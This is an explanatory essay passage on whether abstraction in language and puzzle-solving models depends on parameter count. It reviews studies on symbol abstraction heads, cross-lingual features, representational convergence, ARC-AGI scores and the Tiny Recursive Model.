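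The variables aren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of heads also contain some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model follows symbolic rules exactly or only approximates them. They found the same three stages in letter-string analogies and in word analogies, such as antonyms. The heads involved in word analogies overlapped little with those for the other tasks, so the model seems to implement a common strategy with largely different heads rather than use one all-purpose module for abstraction.

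### Which smaller models have the mechanism

The researchers looked for the three kinds of heads in 13 models:

| Family | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million, 335 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion | no robust symbol abstraction heads |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | all three kinds |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion | all three kinds |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | all three kinds |

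With ten examples in the prompt, all but the GPT-2 models solved the task almost perfectly. So a model can have the whole mechanism with 2 billion parameters and doesn't need 36 times as many.

The apparent threshold in the table between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters may reflect training data rather than model size. Yang and colleagues say only that the mechanism may need a certain scale of one or the other. GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, on the order of 10 billion tokens. Google trained the smallest Gemma-2 model, which is close to GPT-2 in size, on about 2 trillion tokens.

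Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the role of data directly by training a model with the design of GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the table, from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. Because the task used smaller vocabularies, the model had 86 to 94 million parameters. It developed symbol abstraction heads, though the original GPT-2 Small and the much larger GPT-2 models show no robust sign of them.

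To measure how far a model relied on variables, Li and Webb averaged its states at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. In a new prompt, they subtracted one average from the state at that position and added the other. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer that the other rule requires. It depended heavily on the training data:

| What varied in the data | Least varied | Most varied |
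|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 tokens) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The last row is the most informative. When every token had a fixed role, half occurred only as A and half only as B, so a model could do the task by learning each token's role. Models trained this way were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind, but the flip rate shows that they hardly used the variables. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. So models of the same size can give nearly perfect answers with or without the abstract representation.

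With few tokens, the mechanism sometimes appeared long after the model had begun to solve new examples by other means, a delay that resembles grokking. The transformer design wasn't essential. A plain network without attention, with about 17 million parameters, reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

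These small models reproduce only the first of the three stages. They apply the rule by rotating the representations of the query tokens instead of using symbolic induction and retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need more varied rules. Size could still matter for those stages, or for learning the first one from ordinary text, where such patterns are rare. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) report in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and complete it.

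### Features shared between languages

Grammatical number and tense are abstract in a different way, since "dogs", "chiens" and "Hunde" are different words but all plural. Brinkmann and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe on the middle layer and listed the 32 sparse features that most influenced it. The lists for two languages shared up to about 21 features, or half of all the distinct features on both lists. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

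Removing every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61 percent in Llama-3-8B, close to chance. Removing only the most general quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent, so the probes' accuracy depends mostly on a small set of very general features. These results don't show whether the model itself uses the features. To test that, Brinkmann and colleagues changed the features during translation and were able to alter the grammar of the output.

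Both models have 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test the effect of size. The overlap was largely the same in both models, which suggests that it doesn't require balanced multilingual data.

Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared models of two sizes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features selected the language of the answer. They also gave Haiku and a smaller model translations of the same paragraphs and measured the proportion of features active in both versions. This proportion was more than twice as large in Haiku, and the difference was especially clear between languages that use different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

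This is evidence for a link between size and abstraction, but it comes from only two models. Anthropic hasn't published the parameter count of either, and the larger one may also have been trained on more or better multilingual text.

### The same reasoning in prose, code and mathematics

Natural languages resemble each other more than they resemble program code. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) therefore expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and the greatest common divisor, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They used three examples of each concept in each form, for a total of 324 texts.

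They then measured how much the model's states differed between every pair of texts, and correlated these differences with two simple patterns, one where texts are alike if they share a concept and one where they are alike if they share a form. They also trained probes to identify the concept in texts of one form and tested them on texts of another, where guessing would be right 5.6 percent of the time.

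| Model | Parameters | Concept correlation | Form correlation | Probe accuracy across forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% |

The concept signal is twice as large in the strongest model as in the smallest. In every model, it peaks in the middle layers and stays well below the signal for surface form.

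However, that gap is smaller than the raw numbers in the table suggest, because only 5.3 percent of the 52,326 pairs of texts share a concept, while 16.4 percent share a form. If a fraction q of the pairs match, even a perfectly sorted set of states can only reach a rank correlation of √(3q(1 − q)), which is 0.39 for concepts and 0.64 for forms. Mistral-7B reaches 52 percent of the maximum for concepts and 82 percent for forms, while GPT-2 XL reaches 26 and 67 percent. Form is still the stronger signal in both models, but the concept signal grows much faster from GPT-2 XL to Mistral-7B.

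Mistral-7B beats the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B on both concept measures. Yuan and Su attribute this to the make-up of the training data, which is plausible, although they didn't vary the data.

Their interventions show no comparable benefit of size. They copied a model's internal state at the end of a text expressing a concept in one form into its processing of the same concept in another form, and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. From English to mathematics, the overlap was between 65 and 73 percent in all five models. From English to code, it was only 16 to 22 percent, and GPT-2 XL had the highest. GPT-2 XL also had the highest overlap from English to Chinese, 50 percent, even though its developers had filtered its training text for English. High overlap therefore can't be a pure measure of shared concepts. The predictions of a model that represents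 the target text poorly may change less because the replaced state held less useful information.

Yuan and Su also isolated ten directions along which the average states of the 18 concepts differ most. Replacing the state along only these directions preserved 90 to 96 percent of the output, compared with 44 to 56 percent when the whole state was replaced. They found that removing the ten directions disrupts the output, which is evidence that the model uses them. The replacement result is weaker evidence of this, because replacing directions that have no effect on the output would preserve 100 percent of it.

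### Hierarchies of concepts

Some concepts include others, as "bird" includes "eagle". Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a geometric form for this relation. Each attribute m, such as "can fly", has a direction ℓₘ and a threshold τₘ, and an object with state v has the attribute if

v · ℓₘ ≥ τₘ

An attribute divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute such as "can hunt" shrinks the region, so more specific concepts lie inside more general ones. This ordering forms a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most general concept that lies inside both and a most specific concept that contains both.

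Xiong tested this on categories from WordNet, a dictionary that records which concepts fall under which. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions recovered the attributes of animals with an F1 score of 82.5 percent, compared with 45 for random directions, and those of events with 71.5, compared with 49. F1 combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Predictions of which concept includes which scored 77.1 for animals and 68.3 for events.

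As Llama 3 models grew from 3 to 70 billion parameters, scores for animals, plants and food improved consistently but modestly. Scores improved much more for events and cognition, whose attributes are less tied to anything perceptible. Xiong suggests that larger models devote more of their capacity to abstract structure, where "abstract" refers to subject matter. A category like "carnivore" is also abstract, in the sense that it holds across very different instances, and the smaller models already handled such categories fairly well.

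Another language model, GPT-4o, produced the attribute labels, so a higher score on "cognition" may partly mean closer agreement with GPT-4o in a domain where people would disagree too. Combining concepts also works less well than the theory suggests. For example, the closest terms to the intersection of "horse" and "zebra" include "stallion" and "pony", which are not zebras.

### Similarity to human judgements of meaning

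In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), twenty people and five language models rated 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions, including space, causality, animacy and emotion. The researchers also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and of 22 listeners, and tested how well the ratings explained the similarity between the storyteller's activity and the listeners'.

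Ratings from both people and models explained some of the brain activity beyond what the sound of the speech explained. Larger models were closer to people in both the structure of their ratings and the link to brain activity. The gains were uneven, and the largest remaining differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. If parameter count were the main limit, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to be widest there. Hong and colleagues expected this pattern because they think people learn these dimensions partly through bodily and social experience, which text doesn't fully convey.

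The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its four models, which also differ in age and training, so the study better supports a claim about "larger or more capable" models than one about size alone. Hong and colleagues cite other work in which training on images as well as text brought models closer to human concepts. The ratings are also answers to questions, and models with quite different internal representations could give similar answers.

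### Whether larger models converge on one representation

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different networks, trained on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The convergence is in similarity structure, meaning which inputs a network treats as alike.

Alignment between vision and language models was measured using about a thousand captioned images, with the images given to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The alignment score is the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models, up to a score of about 0.16.

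Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to be able to compute the best representation, or something close to it. A preference for simple functions narrows the choice further. The second reason has the same gap as the size argument, but the other two could help to fill it. They also ask whether an alignment score of 0.16, out of a maximum of 1, indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with a lot of noise.

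Later evidence on convergence is mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matching pairs of examples, which would be unlikely to work if the two models shared no structure. Yuan and Su also count their results as support for convergence, because the ten concept directions correlated above 0.79 between all pairs of their models. But all of these models were trained on text, so the results don't show whether text and image models converge.

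The most serious objection concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that common similarity measures rise with a network's width and depth even without real convergence. A simple case shows how this can happen. If two networks have unrelated random states with d dimensions, and a researcher compares them on n inputs with a popular measure called centred kernel alignment, the expected score is roughly

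d / (d + n)

With 1,000 inputs, the similarity score rises from 0.5 at 1,000 dimensions to 0.8 at 4,000, even though the networks share nothing. The effect is smaller in real networks because their activity is concentrated in fewer directions. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. This leaves a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models come to represent a wolf as more like a dog than like a carrot, but don't arrange all their concepts in the same way.

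### Correct outputs from disordered internals

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about the internal representations of networks that perform well. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares small networks that each draw one picture by taking a point's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the most interesting of several randomly altered images. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to produce the same pictures.

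The two networks produced practically identical images but represented them differently inside. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth and changing another could close an eye. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of it. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several separate pieces, and entangled because each piece also affects unrelated things. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

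This is still a conjecture for large language models, and the picture networks are tiny and have only one output to learn. But Wang, Yue and colleagues report a similar case, in which transformers needed separate copies of the same fact to make two-step inferences. The mechanism for ABA rules in Llama-3.1 70B is a partial counterexample, because it separates variables from tokens fairly cleanly.

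The two hypotheses can both be true. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the similarities between a network's states, f(x) · f(y) for inputs x and y. Rotating all the states preserves these similarities but changes the mixture of features each unit responds to. Two networks can therefore have the same similarities while only one has cleanly separated components, so a higher alignment score in larger models is not evidence that their internals are better organised.

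### What comparisons within one family can isolate

Models from the same developer have more in common, but they usually still differ in more than size. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B, the only Llama 3 model with about 3 billion parameters, by removing parts of the 8-billion-parameter model and then training the result partly to imitate the outputs of larger models. The improvement that Xiong found between 3 and 70 billion parameters therefore comes from comparing models that learned in different ways. In the Gemma-2 series, Google trained the larger models on several times as much text as the smallest.

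The GPT-2 models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI trained all four on the same text. A twelvefold increase in parameters, from 124 million to 1.5 billion, did not produce robust symbol abstraction heads. This is fairly good evidence that adding parameters wasn't enough by itself within that range and with that data.

The larger of the two Qwen models in Yuan and Su's table has more than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. It has 28 layers instead of 36, but they are wider. Its concept correlation is 0.024 higher. The correlation for Mistral-7B, which has about as many parameters as the larger Qwen model, is another 0.050 higher. So in this small sample, changing the developer made about twice as much difference as doubling the size. Each model comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how much these correlations would vary between runs from different random starting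 points.

To isolate parameter count, researchers would have to train several models of each size on the same text in the same order, and vary width and depth separately. They would also have to decide whether to compare the models after the same number of tokens or at the same loss, because a larger model that is only further along in learning would otherwise appear to be especially good at abstraction. The OLMo models of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to this design than the public model families did, and the larger ones acquired the features of rare tasks faster.

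## Tests of abstraction in small and large models

A large parameter count is not necessary for abstraction if a small model can pass a good test of it, and not sufficient if a large model fails one. Much of the evidence on both points comes from ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that people find easy.

### What an ARC puzzle asks for

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first of these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which some rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Ten numbers stand for the colours of the cells. In this simple made-up example, 0 is an empty cell and slashes separate the rows:

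| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 0 0 / 0 5 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 5 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 4 / 2 0 0 / 0 0 4 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 4 / 2 0 4 |
| Test | 7 0 0 / 0 0 6 / 7 1 0 | ? |

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column and pile up, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 7 0 0 / 7 1 6. The rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row" fits the first example but not the second, where one 4 lands on top of the other. The colours in the test don't appear in the examples, so associations between particular colours don't help. Guessing is almost certain to fail, because a 3-by-3 grid can be filled in a billion ways and real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns.

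Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of the first set, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. Each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

### A network with 7 million parameters

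The best-known evidence that abstraction doesn't need a large model is the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built from a network with only two layers. The network works with three things: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of intermediate results z. It repeats two steps:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Both steps use the same network f. After three such cycles, training compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters, and the network then continues from where it stopped, for up to 16 rounds. In total it runs 3 × 7 × 16 = 336 times, which gives it the depth of a 672-layer network with the parameters of two layers. (Sharing parameters between layers also helped the transformers of Wang, Yue and colleagues to combine two facts.)

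Jolicoeur-Martineau compared TRM's scores on the public evaluation puzzles with those of other models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Small network, single pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
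| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

DeepSeek R1, an open language model trained to reason in writing, has about 96,000 times as many parameters as TRM. Grok 4 scored well above TRM on both tests, and later large models have scored even higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, as it reports in *Claude Opus 5*. But a small model can show that size isn't necessary just by learning abstract rules, and TRM solved well over a hundred puzzles that each had a different rule.

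Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested TRM on Sudoku, where extra parameters made it worse. After training on 1,000 puzzles, a two-layer version solved 87.4 percent of new ones, while a four-layer version with twice the parameters and about the same total depth solved 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to overfitting on too little data, but has no theory of why repeating a small network works so much better than using a large one.

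### How narrow the skill is

TRM can't read a sentence, and each kind of puzzle needs its own trained network. Jolicoeur-Martineau also helped it by making 1,000 variants of every ARC puzzle, swapping colours and rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. The network learns from them that a rule usually stays the same under such changes. At test time, TRM attempts 1,000 variants of the puzzle and gives the most common answer.

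*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a published version of TRM on 400 puzzles. The model solved 40 percent with voting and 29.25 percent with a single attempt at each. Repeated refinement contributed less than one might expect, because the answer was already right after the first step in 38.25 percent of cases. Repetition may still be important during training.

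A more serious limitation is that TRM receives a label for each puzzle, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the network. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the labels with blank or random ones, accuracy fell to zero. They suspect that the label retrieves a program for the puzzle, which the small network then carries out. According to Chollet and colleagues, models of this kind do their task-specific training at test time, using the examples in the puzzles they have to solve. So TRM has to learn a new rule by gradient descent, while a language model can pick one up from examples in its prompt.

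The labels also cast doubt on the figure of 7 million parameters. According to the settings in Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper, the ARC-AGI-1 version trained on 960 puzzles in 1,000 variants each, with a label of 512 numbers for each variant. The labels therefore hold about 490 million adjustable numbers, which can't be included in the 7 million. Since TRM uses only one label at a time, 7 million is closer to a count of active parameters, like that of a mixture-of-experts model. Even with all the labels counted, DeepSeek R1 is more than 1,300 times as large as TRM.

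CompressARC, a network that Chollet and colleagues describe, is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. It is trained to find the shortest description of the puzzle, so its objective includes the preference for simple rules that larger networks seem to have by default. Here, too, the designers built in knowledge that a general model would have to learn, in this case some of the puzzles' symmetries.

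### More from the same number of parameters

The number of parameters these small networks need to reach a given ARC score has fallen. TRM scored higher with 7 million parameters, not counting labels, than its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, did with 27 million. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) then reported improvements on TRM's published results of 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 points on ARC-AGI-2.

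They replaced TRM's answer and intermediate results with a single state s. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

s ← (1 − a)s + a · f(s + x)

where a ranges from 1 in some parts of the state to 1/49 in others. A part with a = 1 keeps only the network's latest output, while a part with a = 1/49 changes slowly and averages over many outputs. Only the slow half of the state determines the answer. Glass and colleagues argue that this delay keeps the network from memorising.

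Their Sudoku experiments support that explanation. A plain version with a single state solved more than 99 percent of its training puzzles but at most 57.4 percent of new ones. TRM solved 88.3 percent of new puzzles, and the version with slow and fast parts did 3.8 points better. Both had the same number of parameters, about 5 million, and trained on the same 1,000 Sudokus.

Language models have also improved at a fixed size, though less evenly. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) asked models to infer a function, such as swapping the first two elements of a list with the next two, from four examples. Among three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, LLaMA got 1.2 percent right, LLaMA 2 got 10.8 percent and Zephyr got 29.2 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters, got 15.3 percent, about half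 of Zephyr's score with 25 times as many parameters.

Part of the improvement had little to do with abstraction. The original LLaMA often wrote more examples instead of answering, and training a model to follow instructions can fix that. None of the 7-billion-parameter models got more than 1.5 percent on ARC puzzles, so a smaller model was enough only for easier rules.

### Early failures of large language models

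Larger models also did badly on ARC. When Gendron and colleagues presented the grids as lists of numbers, GPT-4 solved 11.9 percent of the problems. Text-Davinci-3 solved 10.5 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo only 3.3 percent, although both were versions of the same 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had tuned differently. Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not consistently improve their results on the other tests.

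Gendron and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 on multiple-choice puzzles in which one shape changes from picture to picture according to a rule. The model solved 97.7 percent of new puzzles of that kind, but only 55.7 percent when each picture contained four shapes. Guessing would get 12.5 percent right, so the model had learned something that carried over to the harder puzzles, but it had trouble combining the rules. The researchers concluded that language models of this type lacked fundamental properties needed for abstract reasoning.

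Later scores showed that this conclusion was too strong, but the failures are still good evidence that size isn't sufficient. A model with 175 billion parameters had more than enough to represent the falling-cells rule. Two years later, DeepSeek R1 had nearly four times as many parameters but solved only 1.3 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

### Different scores from one model

By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues verified that it reached 54 percent inside a harness, which is software that runs a model repeatedly and feeds the results back to it. The harness, made by Poetiq, raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31 but didn't change the model's parameters.

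ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, replaces the fixed examples with interactive environments that the solver has to explore to find out what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the environments, while the best language model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text available to it as it works).

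Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison includes a similar case, in which a custom system built on Grok 4 did better than Grok 4 alone:

| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two scores in each row come from one model, so parameter count can't explain the difference between them. Size may well have contributed to the differences between models, but outsiders can't tell how much, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for their leading models and made other changes at the same time. They trained the models to reason in writing before answering, and let them reason for much longer. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for longer reasoning, used 138,000.

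Chollet and colleagues attribute much of the progress in 2025 to such loops, in which a system uses feedback to improve a solution step by step. They add that a harness works only if the underlying model knows enough about the subject, which could give a larger model an advantage. They also warn that this dependence on knowledge creates new forms of contamination, even when the test puzzles are private. A high ARC score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with this type of puzzle.

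### Following the rules of an invented language

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested abstraction with constructed languages, or conlangs. The prompts described the rules of a language but gave no examples of correct output. In one task, the suffixes -qw, -jx and -kz mark past, present and future in the first language, but future, past and present in the second. To translate a past-tense verb, a model has to replace -qw with -jx, because keeping -qw would put the verb in the future tense. The full task has about 15 such constraints. A harder version has about 17, and the model has to write its answer in numbers and punctuation that don't occur in the prompt.

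The researchers ran each task 50 times per model and combined exact matches and near misses into one score, with higher values for better translations:

| Model | Parameters | Letters | Numbers and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 32 billion | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3, without it | 32 billion | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 0.21 | 0.12 |
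| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3, which have the same parameters. The version that reasoned in writing scored twice as high on the harder task, and only that version came close to the correct answer in a typical run. Llama 3 did worst, although it is more than twice as large as Qwen3 and OLMo 2. It was also the only model without further training after next-token prediction, so its low score may reflect that missing training rather than its size.

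Across all the tasks, performance correlated at 0.71 with both the use of written reasoning and additional training, and at −0.46 with parameter count. The negative correlation depends heavily on an unconfirmed estimate that GPT-4o has 1.8 trillion parameters. Zimmerman and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. With five models, an ordinary correlation has to be about 0.88 or stronger to meet the usual standard of significance, and two of the five are the same model. The results suggest that a smaller model with a better strategy can outperform a larger one on abstract rules, but they don't show that size is a disadvantage.

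### Associations with abstract words

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared people and 21 language models on words such as "justice" and "theory". In the main experiment, each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and word association. They measured how strongly the models' mix of categories for each word correlated with people's.

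The best model reached a correlation of about 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. All of them relied more on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states less often, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. A second experiment with 236 abstract words gave a best correlation of about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between people. (The human figures compare averages over groups, so one individual would agree with the average less closely.)

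When the models instead rated how strongly 751 nouns related to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality and time, the best correlation was about 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can apply these dimensions when asked about them, but don't use them in a human-like way when answering freely.

The parameter counts of the closed models are estimates, so neither the flat trend nor the rising one is precise. The contrast between them is still informative because both trends come from the same models and estimates. A model can sort new words correctly by emotion or morality but still have associations quite unlike a person's. By the definition used here, such a model has learned the concept, since it can apply it to new instances. If the concept must also work as it does in people, this study gives little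 evidence that adding parameters helps.

### Intelligence as doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish intelligence from capability. For them, passing more tests isn't enough for intelligence. Their example of capability is a calculator, which does arithmetic better than any person but can't modify its methods for a new kind of problem. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic but can explain many phenomena with a few basic ideas, such as the inverse-square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. On this view, a model that gains a new ability for every increase in parameters does "more with more", and its growing list of abilities isn't evidence of intelligence.

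A sentence of explanation can give a person an understanding of a task that a monkey acquires only through long training. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated this kind of learning in a language model. The models' behaviour on the conlang tasks comes fairly close, since they followed unfamiliar rules from a description alone, but the tasks don't show whether the description reorganised anything inside the models.

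TRM seems efficient only when measured by its parameter count. To solve a single puzzle, it runs its network 336 times for each of 1,000 variants, or 336,000 times in total. Training it takes three days on four powerful processors. People solve such puzzles with no special preparation. A large language model uses far more parameters, but it can attempt a new puzzle without being retrained. Which system is more efficient depends on whether parameters, computation or examples are scarcest.

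Defenders of large models can reply that broad knowledge requires many parameters, however clever the method. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 7 million parameters store 14 million bits, a thousandth of what they think a model needs for English Wikipedia and English textbooks. To apply abstract concepts to law, medicine and car repair, a model has to know a good deal about each. Krakauer and colleagues accept that there may be a great many problems that only brute force can solve, and that language models could be extremely useful for these.

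The reply is stronger for knowledge than for the rules that operate on it, because those rules may take up little of a model's capacity. In principle, a small network could do the reasoning and look up facts elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues think current systems can't yet separate knowledge from reasoning, and they list a method for doing so among the new ideas the field still needs.
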